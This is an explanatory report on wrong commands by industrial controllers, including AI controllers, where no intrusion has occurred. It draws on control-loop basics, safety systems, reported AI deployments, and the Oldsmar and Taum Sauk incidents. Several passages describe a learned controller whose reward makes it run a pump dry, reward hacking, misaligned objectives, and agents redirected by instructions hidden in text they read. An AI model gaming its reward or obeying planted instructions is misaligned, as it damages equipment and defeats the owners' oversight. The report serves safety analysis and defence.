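# Decision integrity risk: when an AI controller in an industrial plant chooses wrong actions without any intrusion

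## How a plant is controlled and where AI comes in

Decision integrity risk is the risk that a controller in an industrial plant chooses the wrong action for the plant's true state, even though nobody has broken into the controller and the equipment works. The controller may open the wrong valve, keep a pump running into a full tank, or fail to raise an alert. The phrase is recent and used loosely, but the problem is older than AI. A working thermostat hung above a radiator makes the same kind of mistake and leaves the room cold.

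Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as valves, pumps and furnaces. It runs refineries, power stations, waterworks and the heating systems of large buildings. For decades, OT controllers followed rules that an engineer had written out in full. Companies are now adding models that learned their behaviour from data or simulation, and a few of those models send commands to live equipment.

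### One control loop, step by step

For example, a plant might have a tank four metres high. Liquid drains from the bottom at whatever rate the rest of the plant uses it, and a valve at the inlet lets more in. To keep the level at 2.0 metres, an operator enters that number on a screen in the control room. This number is the setpoint, the target value that a control loop is designed to hold.

In its 2023 guide to OT security, NIST, the US standards institute, describes a control loop as a sensor, a controller and an actuator acting on a process. In the tank, the level sensor sends the controller a reading of 1.8 metres. The controller subtracts this from the setpoint and gets an error of 0.2 metres. It then follows a simple rule, which is to open the valve to 50% plus 10 percentage points for every 0.1 metre of error. The valve, which is the actuator, moves to 70%. More liquid flows in, the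 level rises, the sensor sends a new reading and the cycle starts again. A cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

This rule has a well-known flaw. Suppose the valve must stand at 60% to balance the outflow. The rule gives 60% only while there is an error of 0.1 metre, so the level settles at 1.9 metres and stays there. Engineers cure this with a second term that keeps growing for as long as any error remains, and they often add a third that responds to how fast the error is changing. The result is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool of industrial control:

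u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

Here e is the error, u is the command to the valve, and an engineer tunes the three constants Kp, Ki and Kd to suit the tank.

The formula uses the sensor's reading, not the actual level. If the sensor reads 0.3 metres low, the controller will hold the reading at 2.0 metres and the liquid at 2.3 metres, possibly for months, while the screen shows the loop working normally. Engineers call this kind of error sensor drift when it develops slowly.

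The level controller can also write the setpoint of a second loop, which regulates the flow through the valve, instead of moving the valve itself. In a large plant, a supervisory controller sends setpoints to many local controllers in the same way. A program with permission to write setpoints can therefore control a whole unit without moving any valve directly, and much of the AI used in plant control works by writing setpoints.

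### Alarms, interlocks and the safety instrumented system

Several safeguards back up the control loop. At 2.6 metres, for example, an alarm sounds, and an operator has to work out what is wrong and act. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator, puts the chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at about one in ten in a well-designed system, and at one in a hundred at best.

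When the level reaches 3.0 metres, an interlock shuts the inlet valve regardless of the level controller's output. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds. HSE calls logic that forces an action a "trip" and keeps "interlock" for logic that blocks a dangerous command, such as one to start the feed pump while the tank is full. The interlock blocks the command whether it comes from an operator or an automatic controller. That includes an AI controller, provided its commands have to pass through the interlock to reach the equipment.

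The tank's last safeguard, at 3.4 metres, is the safety instrumented system. This is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is passed. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically have one.

Keeping the safety system separate makes it less likely that one fault will disable both it and the control loop. If the two shared a level sensor, the drift that overfills the tank would also hide the overfilling from the safety system. The 61508 Association's guidance *Integrated and Separate* (2017) lists such common causes of failure first among five reasons for separation under IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems. The association is an industry body for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Separation also lets engineers change the ordinary controls,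 which they do far more often than they change the safety system. It makes the safety system easier to validate, easier to secure against tampering, and less work to analyse. The freedom to make changes matters more when a learned model controls the plant, since its owners may want to retrain it every time the plant changes and will not want to revalidate the emergency shutdown each time.

The Association describes a range of designs for control and safety systems, from those with no connection between the two, through those that share a network or an engineer's workstation, to a few that run control and safety logic in the same unit. The closer a design is to the last of these, the more work the owner must do to show that one fault cannot make both fail.

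Even a completely separate safety instrumented system acts only on thresholds set in advance. It does not respond when a controller holds the tank at the wrong level below 3.4 metres, or raises no alert while a pump wears out, because neither error reaches a threshold.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly sort a plant's devices and networks into the layers of the Purdue model, numbered from 0 (the equipment) to 5 (the head office). In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published guidance that describes what AI does, or might do, at each layer.

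| Level | What sits there | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Nothing itself; the devices supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models spot anomalies, balance loads or help keep a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including operators' screens | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
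| 3 | Site-wide supervision and stored plant data | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and agents help with workflows; other models analyse OT and business data together |

Most of these uses involve monitoring or advising. The agencies place predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models mainly at levels 4 and 5, where the language models often work on data that has already left the control network. An AI system that writes setpoints sends them from level 2 or above to level 1, and the agencies list no example of such a system.

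Their definition of AI is also wide enough to include ladder logic, the rung-by-rung rules that factory controllers have used for decades, and even some safety instrumented systems. The share of plants reported to "use AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the respondents had in mind.

### Four kinds of decision-maker

In this report, a controller is anything that turns measurements into commands. The oldest and still most common kind uses fixed logic, such as a PID formula, an interlock or ladder logic. It can change only what engineers have connected it to, and only in ways they have specified. An engineer can read the rule to find out why the controller acted. Its mistakes come from bad measurements or from situations its engineers did not anticipate.

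A learned model that only predicts or advises does not change anything in the plant by itself. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that a Honeywell assistant at the company's Port Arthur refinery in Texas forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms, and left the response to the operators. *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, in Chemical Processing, describes a more ambitious system that the German chemical company built from over a million pre-calculated simulations. The system recommends operating conditions for plants in Marl and Antwerp within seconds, and operators review the advice before they adjust anything. Steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on the model. Advice can therefore affect how a plant runs, but it does so through a person, who may notice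 that it is wrong or may miss the error if the model has been right for a year.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. For the tank, an engineer might award a point for each minute the level stays within five centimetres of the setpoint and deduct points for energy used. The controller tries actions thousands of times in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn more points. What it learns depends on the reward and on how closely the simulator matches the plant. Once connected to the plant, it changes setpoints, or in some cases moves valves directly, without anyone approving each change.

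The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) followed this route at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Its engineers built a simulator, trained and evaluated several agents in it, and then introduced them in three phases, until the agents controlled the core of the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, the agents work through the plant's existing control system, and its interlocks stayed in place. Engineer Live also says the agents adapt to scenarios that were not in their training, but Yokogawa itself defines such AI as able to do this only "to a certain extent".

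Language model agents are the newest kind. Each is a large language model that reads plant data and calls tools, which are functions in the surrounding software that can, for example, look up a temperature, run a simulation or write a setpoint. The tools determine what the agent can change. A model that only advises operators becomes a controller, with no change to its training, once it has a tool that writes setpoints. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, as CISA and ASD's ACSC note, so the same readings may not produce the same action twice. An engineer who replays the inputs to a PID loop, by contrast, gets the same command.

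An AI controller's effect on a plant therefore depends on both the type of model and its control authority, which is what the owner lets it do by itself, from advising to acting without approval. Sight Machine (2026), an American software company, sells the choice of authority as a feature of its agents. They start by analysing and recommending, and a manufacturer that comes to trust them can let them control particular settings.

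### From advice to action in 2025 and 2026

Few plants are publicly known to let AI act without approval. Yokogawa announced the Fadhili agents in October 2025 and reported first results of 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases), about 5% less power and far fewer manual interventions. These are the supplier's figures, from an evaluation that was still running. In January 2026 the petrochemical company Borouge completed a proof of concept for "autonomous operations" with Honeywell in a live plant at Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates, as WAM reported in *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026). Borouge announced potential gains, such as up to 20% less downtime, but did not specify which decisions the AI made alone.

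Robert Lee, chief executive of the OT security company Dragos, writes in the company's *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) that organisations are starting to move AI out of supporting roles and into the control loop. Lee reports some early deployments of agents in sectors such as battery, solar and wind farms and mining. Lee names no sites, and Dragos sells protection against these risks, but its staff see inside many plants.

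People who build control systems describe slower progress. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, write that most industrial agents are at the stage of monitoring and notifying. Their typical agent notices that a machine's failures depend on how many cycles it has run rather than how many months have passed, and suggests a new maintenance schedule, which an operator accepts or rejects. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* likewise finds that agents coordinate work, such as deciding which technician to send or which part to order, far more than they run machines. Suppliers' latest products fit that description. The language model agents that Emerson (2026) announced on 1 December work in process simulation and refinery planning software. Evonik is still developing a way to transfer its model's results to the control system automatically.

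Surveys give a rough idea of how widely AI is used in industrial control. *Industrial AI moves into physical operations* (IT-Online, 2026) reports a Cisco survey in which 61% of organisations used AI in live industrial operations, but that figure includes camera inspection, logistics and energy forecasting. *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a more relevant 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body. Some 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, most of them through a cloud connection.

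If both answers describe the same group of organisations, at most about one in ten would have AI that is known to be able to write to the controls (0.37 × 0.26 ≈ 0.10). That would be a minority, but no longer a negligible one. Owners of a further 26% of deployments were unsure whether their AI could write to the controls. SANS suggests this is because the AI platform provider, the cloud host and the automation vendor each supply part of the system, and none of them documents what the whole system can do.

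### AI for OT security is a separate matter

Many published figures on "AI in OT" concern AI that defends the plant's network rather than AI that controls the plant. It looks for intruders, keeps a list of devices or sorts security alerts. A wrong decision may cut off a connection or miss an attack, but it does not ordinarily set the level in a tank. For example, Trend's *Honeywell: 99% expect AI to shape OT cybersecurity in next 2-3 years* says that in Honeywell's 2026 benchmark report, 72% of respondents use AI to detect threats and 23% report that it does so autonomously. These figures don't measure how many plants let AI control equipment such as valves.

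The security surveys also differ from one another. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) puts agents in production for OT security at only 5.0%, based on research that Nozomi and another security vendor sponsored. Different samples and definitions of "agent" could explain much of the gap.

One job can still affect the other. Timo Lindfors, head of the networks business at the IT company Advania, told ETN, a Finnish technology news site, that a wrong change to a production network can halt production or create a safety problem. He knew of no Finnish site where AI makes such changes without human approval. In Nozomi's survey, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped and reviewed which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or the continuity of operations.

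## What decision integrity risk means and how it differs from other risks

Security specialists sort computer system failures into losses of confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data, and availability means that the system works when someone needs it. Integrity usually means that nobody has changed the data or commands without permission, but it can also mean that the data are correct. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, uses both meanings within a few lines. It first describes a guarantee against unauthorised changes, then covers whether the information is accurate.

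Integrity can mean that data is unaltered or that it is correct. When a sensor drifts, its reading can reach the controller exactly as the sensor sent it and still be wrong. Decision integrity risk applies the second meaning to actions, because a genuine command can also be wrong for the plant.

Trainers often tell newcomers to operational technology (OT) to put availability first, integrity second and confidentiality last. *Rethinking the CIA Triad in Operational Technology Environments* (2026), by the security consultancy IOActive, says this advice began as a correction for people coming from office IT and that the industry has since mistaken it for a design principle. A plant that keeps running on wrong commands can suffer more harm than one that stops. Stuxnet, Triton and Industroyer, three well-known attacks on industrial systems, all targeted integrity.

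### A test in symbols

Four symbols are enough to state the definition exactly:

- x is the true state of the plant at the moment of the decision.
- y is the measured state, meaning the readings that reach the controller.
- u is the action the controller chooses. Leaving a pump running counts as an action, and so does raising no alert.
- A(x) is the set of actions that are acceptable when the plant is in state x.

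A decision integrity failure occurs when u is authentic (it came from the controller and nobody altered it on the way), authorised (the owner lets the controller send such commands) and on time, and yet

u ∉ A(x)

which means that u lies outside the set of acceptable actions. An authentic command does not rule out an attacker further upstream, who may have forged y or tampered with the controller's training data. The narrow definition therefore adds one condition, that no intrusion lies anywhere between the sensor and the command.

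Engineers already have tools for checking whether a command is authentic, authorised and on time. Checking it against A(x) is harder because the network carries only y, so no device on it has x.

Somebody also has to decide which actions belong in A(x). A workable rule is that an action is acceptable if, starting from x, it keeps the plant within its limits until the next chance to correct it. The limits come from equipment manuals, operating procedures and safety studies. They may cover product quality and wear as well as danger to people, and an owner who adds a limit on energy use will count more decisions as failures. An acceptable action need not be the best one, so a controller that uses slightly more steam than necessary still passes. If nobody wrote the limits down before an incident, investigators are likely to end up arguing over whether they are judging the decision in hindsight.

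A controller can fail the test in two ways. It may choose an action that suits the readings when the readings misrepresent the plant, as the thermostat above the radiator does. Or it may choose a bad action even though the readings are accurate, perhaps because it uses a learned model whose training did not include the current situation. A plant may also lack a sensor for the quantity that matters, in which case y is accurate but omits the information the controller needs.

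The condition that the equipment works is harder to apply when a sensor is faulty. A sensor that sends nothing is an equipment failure. But a drifting sensor still sends plausible numbers, and the controller and valves respond to them as designed, so it makes sense to count the resulting wrong action as a decision integrity failure. A maintenance engineer could fairly call the same event an instrument fault.

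This test does not establish whether the controller is to blame, because the result depends on the plant's true state. A controller can fail even when it makes the best possible use of its readings, and it can pass by luck after misreading the plant.

### One dry pump, four causes

Suppose a pump draws 6 cubic metres an hour from a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres. With nothing flowing in, the level falls by one centimetre a minute. Below 0.4 metres the pump starts to take in air, and its shaft seal, without liquid to cool it, can burn out within minutes. A(x) therefore contains both "run" and "stop" above 0.4 metres, but only "stop" below that level.

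One night the delivery that normally refills the tank is late. The level falls from 0.5 metres at 02:00 to 0.4 metres at 02:10. At 02:11 the pump is still running. Four causes could explain this, and a security monitor (software that watches network traffic and login records for signs of intruders) would show something different for each.

In the stolen login case, an intruder has used an operator's password to switch the pump to manual and left it running. The monitor may flag a login at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar machine, followed by a change of mode. If the intruder used the control room's own computer during a normal shift, the record will look much like an operator's mistake.

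In the forged-reading case, an intruder replaces the level signal with a steady 1.5 metres. The controller keeps the pump running, which would be right if the level really were 1.5 metres. Its command is authentic, authorised and on time, so it gives the monitor nothing to flag. The monitor may still flag the unknown device or the duplicate messages that carry the false value, but those signs will be missing if the intruder tampered with the wiring at the sensor.

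The controller crashed at 01:50, and the module that drives the pump has held the last command it received, "run". No person or system made a decision at 02:10. This is an availability failure, which a monitor that checks whether devices respond will flag quickly.

The fourth cause is a wrong choice by a sound controller. A learned controller receives the correct reading of 0.39 metres and leaves the pump on. Its developers trained it in a simulator with a reward that deducts points for every pump start, because starts wear out the motor. In the simulator the delivery always came in time, so waiting always earned a higher score. The monitor flags nothing because a known device is sending a permitted value on schedule.

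| Cause | Is the command authentic? | What the security monitor shows | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | No, an intruder sent it | Perhaps an odd login and a change of mode | Intrusion |
| Forged reading | Yes | Perhaps a strange device or duplicate messages; a normal command | Intrusion; decision integrity only in the wide sense |
| Crashed controller | There is no new command | A device that has stopped responding | Availability |
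| Wrong choice | Yes | Normal traffic | Decision integrity |

The pump provides better evidence than the network. As it loses liquid, its motor does less work and draws less current, whatever the cause. An operator watching the current can stop the pump without knowing whether there is an intruder.

An interlock that stops the pump below 0.4 metres would also protect it from the learned controller's choice. It would not help against the forged reading if it used the same level signal, or after the crash if it ran inside the same controller. With a working interlock, the learned controller's decision would still have been wrong but would have done no damage. An owner who counts only burnt-out pumps will miss such decisions, and a later change to the interlock could allow them to damage the pump.

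The cause also matters after the incident, because it determines the fix. New passwords won't change a reward that favors keeping an empty pump running. If the owner calls in a security team and it finds no intruder, the controller may run the pump empty again the next time a delivery is late.

### Clark and Wilson's storeroom

The idea that integrity includes agreement with the real world is nearly 40 years old. In April 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, presented a paper comparing commercial and military security. They argued that computer security had concentrated on the military's need for secrecy and neglected what businesses need most, correct records. That October, 38 specialists met to examine Clark and Wilson's model. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke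 and Ruthberg, 1989) contains the results and further comments from both men.

The model uses ideas from bookkeeping. Programs may change important data only through approved transactions that keep the records consistent, no single person may control a whole transaction, and a log records everything. Someone also checks the data from time to time, and the workshop group that Wilson reported for divided this check into two parts. In a storeroom, the first part is checking that the stock records balance, and the second is counting what is in the bins. If the records show 60 parts and the bin holds 40, the records can balance and still be wrong. Clark and Wilson call agreement between data and the outside world "external consistency".

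They warned of a system that is "internally consistent but divergent from the real world", and wrote that this can come about by intent or by error, so it does not require an attacker.

Much of this also applies to an industrial plant, where the equivalent of counting the bins is lowering a measuring tape into the tank. The workshop group also thought that two people doing the same task check each other less well than two people reaching the same result by different methods. For the same reason, a second level sensor of the same make, on the same bracket, is a weak check on the first. Comparing the level with the flow is a stronger check. In the pump example, ten minutes of pumping removes one cubic metre, which should lower the level by ten centimetres, so a forged reading that stays at 1.5 metres would not match the pump's flow meter.

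Clark and Wilson acknowledged that their model's formal rules could not easily describe counting stock, because it takes place outside the computer. Predictions were harder still, because nobody can check a weather forecast until the weather arrives. A controller that leaves a pump running is in effect relying on a forecast that liquid will come, so an engineer can often establish only afterwards that a decision lay outside A(x).

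Their model also covers only the data. In the symbols above, external consistency requires y to agree with x, but it does not require u to be a sensible response. The learned pump controller had an accurate level reading, so it met this requirement. Decision integrity extends the same idea from the data to the action taken on it.

Schneier and Ottenheimer's essay comes closer to covering that step. They divide integrity into four areas: the data entering a system, the processing that turns inputs into outputs, storage, and the use of information in ways that suit its context. Several of their examples involved no attacker. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one company's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds while NASA's expected newton-seconds. In the Boeing 737 MAX crash of 2018, faulty sensor data led an automated system to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.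 The commands were authentic and authorised but wrong for the aircraft's true state.

Processing integrity is the area closest to a controller's choice, and Schneier and Ottenheimer define it as turning inputs into outputs correctly. For the orbiter, "correctly" had a clear meaning, because the two programs were supposed to use the same units. A learned controller may have no written rule that gives the correct output for each input. The owner then needs something like A(x) to say that an output was wrong.

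### The narrow and the wide use

The phrase has no settled meaning. CIO Index's *AI Risks in the Enterprise*, an undated article for heads of IT, uses "decision integrity" for office work. It describes companies that keep running normally while plausible but unchecked AI output gets into reports and recommendations, and decisions slowly get worse. This can happen without an attacker, so the causes match the narrow use of the phrase, but the article is not about industrial equipment.

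Security writers more often describe the wide version of this risk, which includes decisions that an attacker has shaped, but they don't call it "decision integrity risk". In HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, calls a hijacked AI agent in a hospital "a corrupted decision-maker". *Agentic AI is critical infrastructure* (2026), from the market research company IDC, recommends that after an incident boards ask which decisions a compromised system influenced, as well as which data leaked.

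Schneier and Barath Raghavan make the most detailed case for the wide view in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025). The title refers to a fighter pilot's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI agents that read web pages and documents take in text that attackers may have written, and a language model has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. An agent can therefore interpret its inputs accurately, respond to them appropriately and still do what an attacker wants. But their list of risks at the "decide" stage includes two that need no attacker. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The other is an objective that does not match the owner's, like that of the pump controller that avoids starts even when this damages the pump.

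The same mixture appears in *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. One of its five dimensions of risk is "control authority", meaning who or what actually controls the outcome, not what the owner permits. It covers misaligned objectives, unsafe handovers between people and machines, and operators who trust automation too readily. All of these can occur without an attack, although the survey builds its framework around adversaries.

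The wide use of the term has a reasonable argument behind it. Koelemij, who has worked in process automation for more than 45 years, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) that AI safety, process safety and cyber security are entry points to the same problem. An overheating reactor responds to temperature and pressure, whoever or whatever caused them. Koelemij concludes that the plant's independent safeguards must cope with a wrong command from any source.

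That is a good reason to design safeguards without regard to the cause, but a weaker reason to record all wrong commands under one heading. The likelihood of an attack depends on who wants to harm the plant and how well its owner defends it, while the likelihood of a wrong choice without an attack depends on the controller's training, its sensors and how often the plant enters unusual states. The repairs also differ, as in the dry pump example. The narrow use of the term separates the two risks and is the one that fits the definition at the start.

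### Where official lists put the risk, and one forecast

American officials have a place for failures without attackers, under broader names. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the US Congress's audit office, sets out three categories of AI risk to critical infrastructure that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued through CISA in December 2023:

- attacks using AI, such as an AI-written message that tricks an employee into giving away a password;
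- attacks targeting AI systems, such as manipulation that makes a system behave harmfully;
- failures in AI design and implementation, which are shortcomings in how people plan, build or run an AI system that lead to malfunctions or harmful behaviour.

Decision integrity risk in the narrow sense is only part of the third category, which also includes availability failures, such as an AI system crashing because of poor programming. The forged reading is harder to place, but the second category suits it best because it is an attack that reaches the AI through its data.

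Dark Reading's *Feds* reports that the US Department of Energy sorts AI risks into four categories. Three involve hostile acts: attacks against AI, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI supply chain. The fourth is "unintentional failure modes", which would include a wrong choice by an uncompromised controller.

Defining a category of risk does not establish how likely it is. GAO examined 17 assessments that federal agencies had written for DHS, covering 16 sectors and one subsector of critical infrastructure. All 17 identified current or possible uses of AI in the sector. Only one estimated how likely any of the risks was, and none combined likelihood and harm into a level of risk. The agencies had only 90 days for the work, and the original instructions from DHS had gaps, which DHS agreed to address. At the end of 2024, these assessments contained no usable figure for how often AI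 in infrastructure might fail without an attack.

The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted on 12 February that misconfigured AI in systems that control physical equipment will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster suggested that the cause might be a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal rather than a hacker. Gartner gives the example of an electricity network in which a predictive model mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off whole regions, a command that would fail the test above.

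Gartner's public announcement gives no method, no probability, and no threshold for how large or long a shutdown would have to be to count. It refers readers to a report for clients. The forecast is also narrower than decision integrity risk, since a model with every setting correct can still choose badly in a situation its training did not cover. The forecast shows that a large advisory company takes accidental AI failures seriously, but an engineer could not use it to estimate the risk at a particular plant.

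### Is this functional safety under a new name?

Functional safety engineers may object that they have studied this problem for decades. IEC 61508, the general international standard in the field, distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out, from systematic failures. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a particular cause, and engineers can remove it only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar. Control logic that leaves a pump running when the tank is empty fits that description well.

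ISO 21448, a standard used by carmakers, comes even closer. It covers vehicles that cause danger although nothing in them has broken, and attributes the danger to "functional insufficiencies", meaning that either the specification missed a situation or the system cannot perform well enough in it. A common example is a camera that fails to make out a white lorry against a bright sky. The pump controller had the same kind of insufficiency because its simulator did not include late deliveries.

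This objection is mostly right. Decision integrity risk involves no new kind of physical failure, and owners need the remedies that functional safety engineers already use, such as independent safeguards, careful specifications and testing against unusual situations. Learning the new term will leave someone worse off if they ignore the existing standards.

The standards leave some gaps, however. IEC 61508 sets requirements for systems that have a safety function, which the ordinary controller of a tank or furnace often lacks. Safety engineers treat such a controller mainly as something that may go wrong and trigger the safeguards, as they do under IEC 61511. If an AI controller spoils a batch, wastes energy for a month or wears out a pump without endangering anyone, a functional safety study may barely cover it. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, but only in road vehicles.

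CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) leaves a similar gap. Its introduction lists models that drift over time among the risks of AI, but its definitions limit "safety" to functional safety and tie "security" to properties such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a drifting model ruins a product without hurting anyone or letting an intruder in, the failure does not clearly fall under either term, unless one reads "integrity" in Clark and Wilson's sense.

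Learned controllers also make the usual methods somewhat harder to apply. Engineers guard against systematic failures largely by writing down what a system must do and checking each stage of the design against it. They can still write requirements for a learned controller, but they can't inspect its decision rule line by line, because training produced it. Randomness in a language model agent's output also makes its failures harder to reproduce. Functional safety methods can still be applied to AI, but engineers have to rely more on tests and on limits outside the model.

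The best argument for a separate term is practical, because without one a wrong command may go uninvestigated. A security team may stop investigating once it finds no intruder, and a safety team may not investigate at all if nobody was in danger. "Decision integrity" gives both teams a category for wrong commands that the controller itself issued. A plant that already records and investigates such commands under another name gains little from adopting this one.

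### Oldsmar and the difficulty of ruling out an intruder

All of this assumes that someone can rule out an intrusion, which can be difficult, as events at a small waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, show. On 5 February 2021 an operator there reported seeing the cursor move across a screen and raise the setpoint for sodium hydroxide from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Waterworks add small amounts of this chemical to make water less acidic, but large amounts are dangerous. The operator immediately restored the setpoint, and the public was not harmed.

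Three days later the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced that someone had gained access through remote-control software. Newspapers around the world reported an attempt to poison a town's water, and the incident became a standard example in talks on OT security.

Two years later, Al Braithwaite, who had been Oldsmar's city manager during the incident, told a conference that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access. He said the employee who raised the alarm had probably made the change by accident. The FBI said publicly only that it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident. Staff error is therefore the likelier explanation, but it has not been proven.

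Even if Braithwaite is right, Oldsmar would not be a clear case of decision integrity failure, because a person entered the number and the automatic controls carried out the command. But the two accounts differ only in who that person was. The command, the setpoint and the events on the screen are the same in both. According to an advisory for water suppliers in Massachusetts, the Oldsmar computers shared one password for remote access, so a login record could not identify who had used it.

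With an AI controller, an investigator has to check whether someone altered the model, its training data or the readings sent to it, as well as the command. For this, the owner needs a protected copy of the approved model to compare with the one in use, the raw sensor data alongside the values the controller received, and a record of each command and who or what sent it. If the controller is a language model agent, the owner also needs a record of everything it read before it acted, because an instruction hidden in a maintenance note could have changed its choice without anyone logging in. Without these records, an investigator can report only that no intrusion has been found.

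## The pumps that overfilled the Taum Sauk reservoir in 2005

Before dawn on 14 December 2005, the pumps of the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri filled a mountaintop reservoir until water ran over its wall. The dam broke, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The controller used fixed logic rather than AI, nobody had broken into it, and it kept to its programmed limits all night. The plant stored its readings minute by minute, so investigators could work out in detail how the overflow and collapse happened.

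Two reports from spring 2006 contain most of the evidence. Staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the plant, wrote the *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (FERC, 2006). *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) gives the conclusions of an independent panel of engineers that the commission appointed.

Taum Sauk stores electricity by using two pumps to lift water from a lower reservoir to an upper one at night, when power is plentiful. During the day, the water runs back down through the pumps, which act as turbines and generate up to 450 megawatts. The upper reservoir sat on the levelled top of Proffit Mountain, inside a ring of piled rock topped by a ten-foot concrete wall. No river fed it, and its designers gave it no spillway because they relied on automatic shut-offs to keep the pumps from overfilling it.

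### How the level sensors came to read low

The reservoir had leaked since it opened in 1963. In autumn 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, covered the inner face with a plastic liner and replaced the level instruments. Three pressure sensors now hung in a plastic pipe that ran down the inner slope, at a height of 1,500 feet above sea level. The control system converted the pressure on the sensors into a depth of water, h, and added the height at which they were supposed to hang:

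level = 1,500 + h

If something lifts the sensors by d feet, they have d feet less water above them, so the calculated level is d feet too low.

The installers tied the pipe to two steel cables, anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope, because bolting it to the concrete would have put holes in the new liner. The pumps discharged through a shaft about 125 feet away, and Hendron and colleagues concluded that the force of the water pushed the pipe sideways. The sensors' wires stayed fastened to a box on the wall, so each bend in the pipe pulled the sensors upward. After the breach, AmerenUE measured a 14-foot sideways bow in the pipe.

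AmerenUE commissioned the *Forensic Investigation and Root Cause Analysis* from Paul C. Rizzo Associates, for which Siemens tested the two pressure sensors that were in use by then. Both sensors' signals rose in step with the pressure. One shifted in cold water, but in the direction that would have made the reading too high and stopped the pumps early.

A separate pressure gauge in the power station, at the other end of the tunnel, gives the best measure of the error. On the morning of 13 December, with the pumps off, it showed a reservoir level of 1,595.88 feet. The reservoir's own sensors showed 1,591.68 feet, 4.2 feet lower.

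The sensors moved again that night. At about 23:20, with both pumps running, the reading fell by 1.5 feet within a minute. FERC calculated that the water should have risen about three feet over the next 20 minutes, but the reading ended only about one foot higher than it had started. Hendron and colleagues attribute the overflow mainly to this episode and estimate that it added at least two feet to the error. That is hard to reconcile with an error of 4.2 feet the same morning, unless the pipe had partly straightened in between, which they thought could happen when the plant released water to generate power. The error therefore jumped up and down, unlike the gradual drift of an ageing instrument.

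### Right for the reading, wrong for the reservoir

The control logic was simple. It stopped one pump at a reading of 1,592 feet and the other at 1,594, and at 1,594.2 it stopped any pump still running. One pump duly shut down at about 04:40. At 05:15 the reading was 1,593.7, so the rule still allowed the last pump to run:

1,593.7 < 1,594

An operator in a distant control room then stopped it by hand, following an instruction to stop just short of the automatic limit. The operator and the software used the same reading, which showed the reservoir as not quite full.

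The water was at about 1,597.7 feet, about 4.0 feet higher than the reading. The lowest section of the wall stood at 1,596.99 feet, so water was running over it 0.7 feet deep. AmerenUE's normal maximum was 1,596 feet, and the pump should have stopped well before the water got this high. In the symbols used earlier, y was 1,593.7, x was 1,597.7, and "run" was outside A(x).

The same numbers give the largest error the logic could tolerate. The reading equals the true level minus d, so the last pump stops automatically when the true level reaches 1,594 + d. To keep the water below the lowest section of wall,

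1,594 + d < 1,596.99, so d < 2.99 feet

With an error of 4.0 feet, the pumps would have stopped automatically at 1,598.0 feet, a foot above the low point. The operator's early stop shortened the pumping by only a few minutes.

The peak level is an estimate, but the main conclusion does not depend on its exact value. Hendron and colleagues estimated 1,597.4 feet from the point at which the water began to rise more slowly, and about 1,597.6 from erosion below the wall. Adding the previous morning's error to the last reading gives 1,597.9. They also calculated 1,596.74 from the bend in the pipe. That level would mean no overflow, but they set the figure aside because the pipe had been straightening since the breach.

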